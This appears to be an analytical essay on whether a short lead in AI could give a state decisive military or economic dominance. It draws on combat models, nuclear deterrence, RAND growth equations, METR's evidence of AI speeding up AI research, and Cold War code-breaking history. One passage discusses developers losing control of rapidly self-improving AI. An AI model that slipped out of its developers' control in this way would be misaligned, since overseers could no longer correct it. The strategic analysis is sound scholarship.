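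In Lanchester's model, the stronger side wins every time because the equations leave no room for luck, not because experience shows it. Hirshleifer notes that the model is what Tullock's formula becomes when m is infinite. The square law also assumes that every unit can find and hit every enemy unit, that units shift their fire at once to surviving targets, and that neither side retreats or brings in reinforcements. If units fight one against one, or fire blindly into an area, strength is only quality times number, so it takes four times the numbers to cancel a fourfold edge in quality. Daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, two of the largest battles of the Second World War, fit none of the basic versions of Lanchester's law well.

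In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) give more weight to quality. They compare generations of AI to generations of fighter aircraft, and expect a fleet of mostly fifth-generation jets to do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. This is compatible with the square law if the new jets are good enough, or if the old ones can't detect them and so can't use their greater numbers. But the jets in this example are three generations apart, so it is weak evidence about a lead of one generation.

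Better AI can also increase the number of drones an army can field. Under the square law, software that makes each drone 20 percent more effective adds 20 percent to a force's strength, while software that lets an army build and control 20 percent more drones adds 44 percent.

### Nuclear weapons and thresholds

A country could win every battle and still be unable to dictate terms if the loser can destroy its cities. A nuclear power has a secure second strike if it could absorb an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one.

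Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani make a similar argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. A lead in AI may therefore not help much in coercing a nuclear rival over the rival's vital interests until the leader can disarm it. Before then, as Fearon allows, the lead may still help against countries without nuclear weapons, or in a fight over territory that the rival doesn't consider vital.

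Lalwani lists three ways in which AI might defeat a second strike: by helping to find and destroy all the rival's weapons, by disabling the networks that control them, or by making missile defence much better. A simple calculation shows how demanding it is to destroy them all. If a rival has a hundred submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, it gets all hundred less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. (This treats each target as a separate gamble. In practice, one good trick might save dozens of launchers at once.)

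The rival can also make the attacker's job harder by playing recordings of submarines underwater, hiding its launchers under netting and building decoys, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to strike back if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone. Fearon adds that even a perfect missile shield would not stop a rival from smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. The attacker would have to get thousands of steps right without having tested the whole plan.

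Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

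Amdahl's law is a good check on the tenfold figure. At the two space companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research is 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration and sales are 21 to 22 percent, and producing and launching the hardware is 31 to 51 percent. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall to about a third to a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove between two thirds and four fifths of the cost of production and launch. Pimpale points out that part of this cost is also office work, and that components are expensive largely because of research and testing. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but AI would have to transform manufacturing as well as design.

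Pimpale's argument also requires a large lead. A rival six to eight months behind would get similar savings six to eight months later if it deployed its AI as quickly, but the leader would need years to build the satellites and interceptors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the same point in general terms in *Against racing to AGI*. They suggest that perhaps no single step in capability gives a decisive strategic advantage over a rival one step behind, and that the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15.

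A sudden jump in capability could change this. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI advances faster than the threatened state can adapt. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites, but it might not notice that software had become much better at finding launchers in images the leader already collects. The leader could then gain a window of opportunity without building new hardware. Its president would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on a system that nobody had tried in a real war. That makes an attack unlikely, though a president who expected to be attacked anyway might take the chance.

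Nuclear strategists also disagree about where the threshold lies. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is nearly useless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the calculation with a hundred targets, going from 95 to 99 percent reduces the expected number of survivors from five to one. On the damage limitation view, this is a real gain, so the value of a lead rises gradually instead of jumping near 100 percent.

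A lead can also make its holder less safe before it reaches any threshold. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), RAND researchers warned that even a modest improvement in tracking a state's missiles could make that state feel much less secure. It might then build more weapons or consider striking first. Horowitz (2026) expects states less confident in their second strike to be more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. The leader would then face a more dangerous rival that it still could not disarm.

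### How to tell which model applies

Past results can help estimate m, which measures how decisive a contest is. If a side that is twice as strong wins eight times out of ten, its odds are 4 to 1. Since 4 is 2 squared, m is 2. A company can do this calculation with its record of bids if it has a measure of quality that doesn't depend on which bids it won. If the weaker side often wins, m is low, and a small lead will take many rounds to produce a clear advantage.

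For a project, the most useful record is the schedule. If a weapons programme spends most of its time waiting for parts, permits or test ranges, a faster model will change little, by Amdahl's law. In an operation with many steps, operators don't need the most reliable model if they can undo a mistake and try again, but they may need it badly if they get only one attempt.

How well the square law fits a battle depends on how many units on each side can see and hit the enemy at once. It is a reasonable first guess for drones over open ground in clear weather, but not for a fight in a tunnel or against aircraft that radar cannot detect.

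Several of these models can apply to the same conflict. AI may help an army design drones faster, though bottlenecks can limit the gain, and then help it field more of them, which increases the army's strength according to the square law. But if the enemy has a secure nuclear arsenal and believes its survival is at stake, winning the drone battle may only bring both sides closer to nuclear war.

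## Theories of whether a lead grows or fades

A seven-month lead matters much more if the rival never catches up than if it catches up next year. Disagreements about short leads are mostly about whether feedback loops widen a lead faster than copying and theft narrow it.

### Why a short lead might be enough

Bostrom's argument for a DSA depends on how long AI takes to climb from roughly human level to far beyond it, and on how far the runner-up trails the leader. If the runner-up trails by seven months and the climb takes three, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If the climb instead takes ten years at a steady pace, the leader is only about a twentieth of the way up when the runner-up starts, and then both are climbing at the same time. Bostrom thought rival projects would usually be a few months to a few years apart, so a climb of days or weeks would probably leave one winner.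 The winner need not have been far ahead at the start, but it must be able to stop the runner-up from finishing the climb too.

Aschenbrenner estimates that the American-led coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. This depends on automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, and the six to eight months by which Chinese models trailed in mid-2026 would equal five to seven years. A one-year lead would equal only ten years, so matching the coalition's advantage would require progress at least twenty times faster than the old pace.

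These are years of progress in ideas, whereas the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn new designs into weapons quickly, and suggests that superhuman hacking might cripple an enemy's forces without any new hardware. Within a lead of months, hacking is much more plausible than building weapons in robot factories.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive strategic advantage doesn't require a sudden jump, because AI would speed up invention while leaks and spying continued at human speed. Suppose a new method takes a year to reach a rival, because somebody has to change jobs, publish a paper or steal a file. If the leader makes ten discoveries a year, the rival is ten discoveries behind. If AI raises the pace to a hundred a year and each discovery still takes a year to spread, the rival is a hundred behind.

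The argument works best against a rival that only copies. A rival that does its own research with AI speeds up too, and can rediscover ten withheld ideas in a tenth of the time it once needed, which is why Kokotajlo's later distinction between a lead in ideas and a lead in clock time matters. A rival can also steal a finished model and benefit at once from every discovery that went into it, including those the leader made last week.

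### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson looks for a route to dominance that requires no attack on anyone. Growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make growth accelerate, because a country could use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. In the simplest version, a country's output follows

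Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. In year 50 the formula makes its output infinite, so the formula can only describe the period before physical limits take hold. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

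Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI lead might raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (Since a 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, the calculation here applies the increase to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

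The leader would also have to do without some of its suppliers, or at least be able to threaten to. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If economies were doubling every year, a country might accept that loss to gain permanent dominance, or reduce its trade gradually to avoid the loss.

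Davidson takes the objection that technology spreads much more seriously than the others. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce, even though it revealed little more than a graph. A rival can also take apart a robot or a phone to learn how it works. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might help a German manufacturer build self-replicating robots, which would then be in Germany.

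Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Governments would have to block profitable exports and accept lower output. Davidson considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson also discusses a scenario in which a small group seizes power in the United States and pursues dominance for its own sake.

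If Kokotajlo's argument about slow leaks is right, such a leader might not have to stop the spread of technology completely. If output doubles every year, a two-year delay leaves the follower with a quarter of the leader's output per person, other things equal. If output doubles every 30 years, the same delay leaves it less than 5 percent behind. In both cases the ratio stays constant, and the follower falls further behind proportionally only if growth keeps accelerating or the delay gets longer.

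A country might also extend its lead by seizing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than all the others. Davidson doubts that this would make a country dominant unless the race for space is winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60 percent of world output could seize over 90 percent of the resources. Otherwise, space would mostly help an already dominant country stay dominant.

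### Theft, sabotage and loss of control

A leader may also fail to get far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that a single step in capability is decisive, cite an argument from diminishing returns. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up, and followers can also learn from the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that this could change if AI keeps finding more efficient training methods faster than those methods become harder to find.

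Theft could erase even a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five protects against a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They expect levels four and five to take much longer than a few months to reach. A thief gets the model but not the people who made it, so a country that steals a model might catch up with the leader and fall behind again within months, unless it has the skill and computers to improve the model or can steal again.

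Their most original objection is that an actor that loses control of its AI doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage. The faster AI improves, the less time its developers have to test each version before they use it to build the next. The rapid progress that would give the leader the largest lead would therefore also make it most likely to lose control of its systems. Aschenbrenner agrees that the danger is real and wants a large lead partly so that the leader can pause for six months of safety work. But a leader that is only seven months ahead would have one month left after such a pause.

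Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these points to revise a game in which two countries each choose whether to race to AGI. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not get a DSA, and the payoff when both race to 1, because of the risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with their payoffs it still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case against racing then depends on their other claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

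In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to prevent such a race. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would derail the project with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. A lead large enough to frighten other states would therefore be worth little.

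Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study, but expect it to gain time at most. Chips and training methods would continue to improve, so developers would eventually be able to do in many small data centres what now takes a large one. Even states with strong cyber forces have seldom done severe, targeted damage, and the leader would also defend itself better, perhaps with AI that finds and repairs its own security flaws. If cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working, only missiles would remain, and a mistake about what a data centre was doing could start a war between nuclear powers.

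Deterrence by sabotage also depends on rivals noticing a dangerous lead in time. An AI company can keep its best model to itself for months, which makes a lead in AI harder to detect than a nuclear test. The threat of sabotage would therefore work better against a lead that takes years to build, with large, visible data centres, than against a sudden advance in software.

### The equations in RAND's model

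Sytsma includes both the widening and the narrowing forces in RAND's model of two economies. The gaps in technology quality (Δx), deployment (Δz) and hardware (Δh) combine with other capital to produce a gap in income per person (Δy). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means that the two are equal, and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

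Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They widen the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. At a typical value of 0.5, a one-year head start makes the leader's technology about 65 percent better than the follower's, before any feedback.

Each λ term is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, it halves about every five years. A positive λx means the technology gap widens, because the leader uses its better AI to build even better AI. Sytsma lets only λx be positive, so the deployment and hardware gaps always tend to close on their own.

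The remaining terms connect the gaps to one another. With a high β, a country learns a lot from using AI, so wider deployment improves its technology. With a high ρ, better technology leads to wider deployment. The τ term slows deployment when it exceeds what the available hardware can support, and β likewise applies only to AI that the hardware can run. With a high μ, a richer country spends much of its extra income on chips and data centres.

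Whether a lead fades depends on these feedbacks. If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps shrink to nothing when

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ.

The first condition is that the technology and deployment gaps tend to close on balance. The second is that this tendency is stronger than the loop in which better technology leads to more deployment and more deployment to better technology. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would close on its own. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

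When hardware is scarce, the feedback loop depends on money instead. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. The main condition for the lead to fade becomes λx(λh + μ) > βμ. Scarce hardware can either slow the leader or protect its lead, depending on how much of its extra income it reinvests.

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four scenarios that all begin with the same six-month head start:

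| Scenario | λx | β | ρ | μ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Quick return to parity |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Lasting but limited lead |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | Very large lead |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Very large lead, in every gap |

In the stable gap scenario, scarce hardware limits the lead. If hardware were plentiful, the lead would grow, because β·ρ (0.08) is greater than λx·λz (0.0225). In the flywheel scenario, the follower copies quickly and AI workers are only as productive as humans, but the leader pulls far ahead because it learns so much from using its AI. In this model, an intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for economic dominance.

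### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the feedbacks. Capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years, because in the model the conditions for a lead to fade depend on the feedbacks and not on the size of the initial gap. If the feedbacks produce divergence, even a tiny lead eventually becomes large.

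A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which would require growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. As the head start increased from 3 to 24 months, the share of runs with such a gap rose from 46 to 62 percent with fast capital and from 39 to 58 percent with slow capital. Slow investment delayed the divergence in income but did not prevent it.

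In many of the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. These runs count as decisive economic advantages because the gap was still growing, but a government would hardly notice the difference between some of them and an ordinary economic lead.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx. Nearly all of the other 82 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and two depended on the development flywheel alone.

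Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The most effective policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and hardware expansion. In its strongest form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but in only 12 percent of those with it. When it failed in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the gap by little more than a year on average. Acting earlier helped, but even early, strong denial worked in only about a quarter of these runs. A weaker policy, which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, hardly ever worked in them.

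A real follower might not be able to use the better policy. China, for example, can't deny the United States advanced chips that China itself struggles to obtain. The simulations show how much a policy would help if the follower could carry it out.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the simulation, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made five eighths of the draws positive. With the other ranges Sytsma chose, every positive draw leads to divergence, so at least 62 percent of runs were bound to diverge.

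It is more informative to look at the two groups separately. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, 82 did, or about 5 percent. Slightly more than half of this second group converged. If λx had ranged from −0.30 to only 0.10, a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and about 42 percent of all runs would have converged instead of 21. (This assumes that the runs with a negative λx would have turned out as before.)

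Even the second group depends on guesses, because Sytsma found no data from which to estimate β and ρ. Sytsma drew both uniformly from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. Given the ranges Sytsma used for λx and λz, their product can't exceed 0.11 when both are negative. So if hardware is plentiful, most draws favour the leader even when its technology gap tends to close. Scarce hardware is the main reason that any large share of runs converged.

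The model also keeps each feedback constant, though a follower that is far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would probably stop growing at some very large size. The model leaves out sabotage, alliances and loss of control. It is still useful for showing that whether a lead will grow depends mainly on whether λx is positive.

### Is AI progress reinforcing itself?

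The historical evidence is much better for a negative λx than for a positive one. Economists often assume that the value of past research declines by about 15 percent a year, and Sytsma derives the lower part of the range from such figures. The upper limit comes from a forecast. Recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times faster for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. The extra speed is three times the current rate, so the result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

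Studies of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress give some support to the assumption that half of software progress matters, but the quarter is a guess. The calculation also treats a yearly addition to the logarithmic gap as if it were λx, which has different units. A leader that becomes four times faster and stays at that speed adds the same amount to the gap each year, whereas a positive λx means that the amount grows with the gap. The calculation also gives a positive result for any increase in the leader's speed, however small, so it can't test whether λx is positive.

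The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. They spent eleven weeks on the investigation, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on unreleased models.

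The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

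*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace.

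Another estimate starts from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The assumption is generous, because AI makes it easy to write long programs. Researchers who write code faster may also still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

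Outsiders have good reason to believe that AI is helping Anthropic improve its models faster, but they can't check how long this might last. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

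METR's estimate also concerns one company's speed, while λx concerns the gap between two rivals. If both use AI to speed up their research, the leader may not pull away. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Little can be inferred about China from either explanation. The lag of Chinese models is more direct evidence, and it has not grown steadily since 2023.

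But a stable lag doesn't rule out a positive λx. Suppose the leader's technology improves by one logarithmic unit a year and the follower is always seven months behind. The gap is then about 0.6. If both double their pace once, the gap rises to about 1.2 and stays there. If their pace doubles every two years, so does the gap, which gives a λx of about 0.35. This would count as explosive divergence in RAND's model, even though the follower still reaches every level of AI seven months after the leader. The follower would become poorer and weaker relative to the leader, but it would lose its chance to catch up only if the leader did something in those seven months that the follower could not undo.

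## American code-breaking computers and Soviet spies

A lead of seven months may be too short to use. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies were at least six years ahead in computing for about three decades. If better machines by themselves gave an intelligence service a lasting advantage, it should be easy to see there.

Much of the evidence comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Johnson wrote *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a history of the NSA, for readers with security clearances and described the agency's failures frankly. The NSA has since released the history with many passages blacked out.

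### The size of the computing lead

The first Soviet atomic bomb, the Berlin blockade and the Korean War all surprised American intelligence. The government was alarmed enough to let the NSA spend tens of millions of dollars on computer research in the hope of breaking the new Soviet codes (Salon, 2013).

In the mid-1950s NSA developed Solo, the first computer made entirely with transistors. In 1962 it began using Harvest, which combined IBM's fastest computer, Stretch, with special equipment for code-breaking. An NSA evaluation found that Harvest was 50 to 200 times as powerful as the best commercial machine, depending on the job. According to the first volume of NSA's history, robots fetched and loaded its tapes, and NSA showed them to visitors for years. The people who ran Harvest remembered it as hard to program and far below its specifications, but NSA kept it until 1976.

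By then NSA was losing its lead over American industry. A retired senior officer, quoted in the foreword to Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic* (2002), recalled that NSA and its forerunners drove the computer industry at first, kept pace with it in the 1960s and struggled to keep up in the 1980s. This did little harm to NSA's lead over the Soviet Union, because NSA could buy the industry's machines, including supercomputers from Cray Research.

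The dates of comparable machines give a rough idea of the Soviet lag:

| Step | American machine | Soviet machine | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a million operations a second | Stretch, 1961 | BESM-6, 1967 | 6 years |
| IBM's System/360 design | System/360, 1965 | Ryad, 1972 | 7 years |
| More than 100 million operations a second | Cray-1, 1976 | Elbrus-2, about 1985 | 9 years |

These are speeds on paper, and the lag in everyday use was probably longer. In 1970 Soviet planners called for a 260 percent increase in computer production, which, as Leese notes, their industry could never have achieved. American analysts disagreed about whether the gap was shrinking. A 1973 RAND report concluded that it had shrunk, while other data suggested it had grown. The KGB did not publish what its own code-breakers used, so the table is a better guide to the two countries' computer industries than to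 their intelligence services.

### Fast machines against good ciphers

American code-breakers had their best years against the Soviet Union before they had any of these computers. *The Korean War* (2005) describes how, after the Second World War, the US Army read messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, a success comparable to its wartime ones. On 25 August 1948 the chief of the Soviet General Staff ordered many units to send enciphered messages only by landline. Over several months, one readable system after another went silent or came back with a new cipher. American code-breakers called the loss Black Friday.

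Matthew Aid, a historian of NSA, writes in the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) that it took the agency almost thirty years to solve high-level Soviet ciphers again. Harvest was in service entirely within that period.

Faster machines helped so little because making a key slightly longer can offset a large gain in speed. A cipher's key is the secret setting that sender and receiver share. An eavesdropper with nothing else to go on can try every key, but there are 2ⁿ keys of n binary digits, so each extra digit doubles the work. If computers double in speed every two years, an eight-year lead makes the leader's machines 2⁴, or 16, times as fast. The other side can offset that by adding four digits to its key. Adding eight digits would more than offset a 200-fold advantage in speed.

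Code-breakers usually look for flaws in a cipher and mistakes by its users instead of trying every key, and a faster computer can help a great deal in finding both. But no computer can break a message encrypted with a one-time pad if the clerks follow the rules. In this system, the sender and receiver share a list of random numbers and use each number only once.

The best-known American success, later named Venona, depended on a Soviet mistake. As the German army advanced in 1941, the KGB office that made its one-time pads produced some of them twice. Richard Hallock, an American army lieutenant, had a small team put the beginnings and endings of some 5,000 Soviet messages onto punched cards, and in October 1943 they found the first signs of reuse. The project exposed Soviet spies in the atomic bomb programme and the British foreign service.

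The machines got the project started, but each translation still took about a year of one person's work, and code-breakers were still working on thirty-five-year-old messages when NSA closed the project in 1980. They also depended on outside help. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa explained how the KGB built its codebooks. FBI agents burgled a Soviet trading company in New York and took the plain and enciphered texts of its messages. Finnish troops had saved half-burned codebooks from a Soviet consulate.

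In the 1950s, officials argued about whether to keep trying to break the high-grade ciphers. A panel under the scientist William Baker concluded that "no national strategy should be based on the hope or expectation" of reading them. Jack Holtwick, a Navy captain, thought a massive attack with a computer costing about $5 million a year would produce enough to justify itself. Frank Rowlett, a former NSA code-breaker who had moved to the CIA, was the leading voice of a third camp, which blamed the NSA's staffing and budget.

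NSA's director, Ralph Canine, responded by asking for $25 million towards a computer a thousand times as fast as existing ones, and President Eisenhower approved it. NSA's history ranks the resulting project, Lightning, as the agency's most lasting contribution to computing. No released document shows that Lightning broke a high-grade Soviet cipher.

NSA did regain some access to enciphered Soviet messages in the late 1970s. Aid cites a sentence the censors left in, which states that code-breaking was then producing its best information since the Second World War. The first Cray supercomputer had appeared in 1976, so computers may finally have become good enough, but a Soviet blunder or a new way of intercepting signals would explain the renewed access equally well. NSA still keeps the details secret.

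### Spies, keys and typewriters

William Weisband, a Soviet agent since 1934, worked among the American code-breakers until the late 1940s. NSA's history concludes that he "almost certainly" gave the Soviet Union information that helped it secure its ciphers. The history doesn't attribute Black Friday to him alone, because Soviet officials had already begun to tighten security in 1946 and may have learned about weaknesses from captured Germans. Kim Philby, the British liaison officer for Venona, was also a Soviet agent. Philby followed the investigation as it closed in on another British diplomat, Donald Maclean, and warned Maclean in time for him to escape.

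Both cases show why spying can be so effective against code-breaking. A broken cipher is valuable only while the enemy keeps using it, so one informer can undo years of work by many mathematicians. *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, an article on Soviet penetrations of NSA, calls this the most dangerous kind of compromise, partly because it can lead an enemy to change its ciphers.

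Spies also narrowed the American lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists on the wartime bomb project, separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet leaders believed the design was genuine because the two reports matched, and their scientists copied it for their first test in August 1949. American intelligence had expected that test to be several years away. Fuchs and Hall shortened the American lead, but the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without any spies. Venona led investigators to Fuchs only after the test, years after he had passed on the design.

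The most damaging case for American communications began in 1967, when John Walker, a Navy warrant officer in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell cipher keys. For almost eighteen years, Walker and three recruits, including his brother and son, photographed these keys, which listed the daily settings for Navy cipher machines. Soviet code-breakers also needed the machines, and in January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with several of the machines on board.

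No computer of the time could have found those keys by searching. According to the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko, the keys let the Soviet Union read more than a million messages. Walker received about $1 million, so the Soviet Union paid him around a dollar a message. That excludes the cost of the ships and stations that intercepted the messages, and Yurchenko may not have known the true number of messages. Canine requested 25 times Walker's earnings for Lightning alone.

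Soviet intelligence could also avoid the ciphers. In 1984, after a warning from an ally, NSA secretly replaced the electronic equipment in the American embassy in Moscow and took the old machines home to examine. NSA's monograph *Learning from the Enemy* describes the operation, which was called Project GUNMAN. X-rays revealed a listening device inside a metal bar of an IBM electric typewriter. The examiners eventually found 16 bugged typewriters, some of which had been in use at the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad since 1976.

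These typewriters printed with a ball that turned to a different position for each letter. Small metal arms set the position, and the device sensed their movements with magnetic detectors, stored a few characters at a time and sent them by radio in short bursts. Soviet listeners could therefore read a secret letter as somebody typed it, before a cipher machine encrypted it. The Soviet Union was years behind in supercomputers but built a device that American inspectors failed to notice for eight years, so a country's computers are also an unreliable measure of its other electronics.

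Other spies gave away American interception methods. In the 1970s Navy divers attached recorders to a cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. Soviet officers trusted the cable enough to send much of their traffic over it unenciphered. Ronald Pelton, who had left NSA deeply in debt, told the KGB about the tap in 1980. A later volume of NSA's history records that Pelton first demanded $400,000 and settled for $35,000 over five years.

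Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI exposed America's human sources to the KGB. In 1985 Ames named most of the agents the CIA was running in the Soviet Union, and the KGB executed at least ten. Hanssen betrayed some of the same people and revealed a costly tunnel the FBI had dug under the Soviet embassy in Washington.

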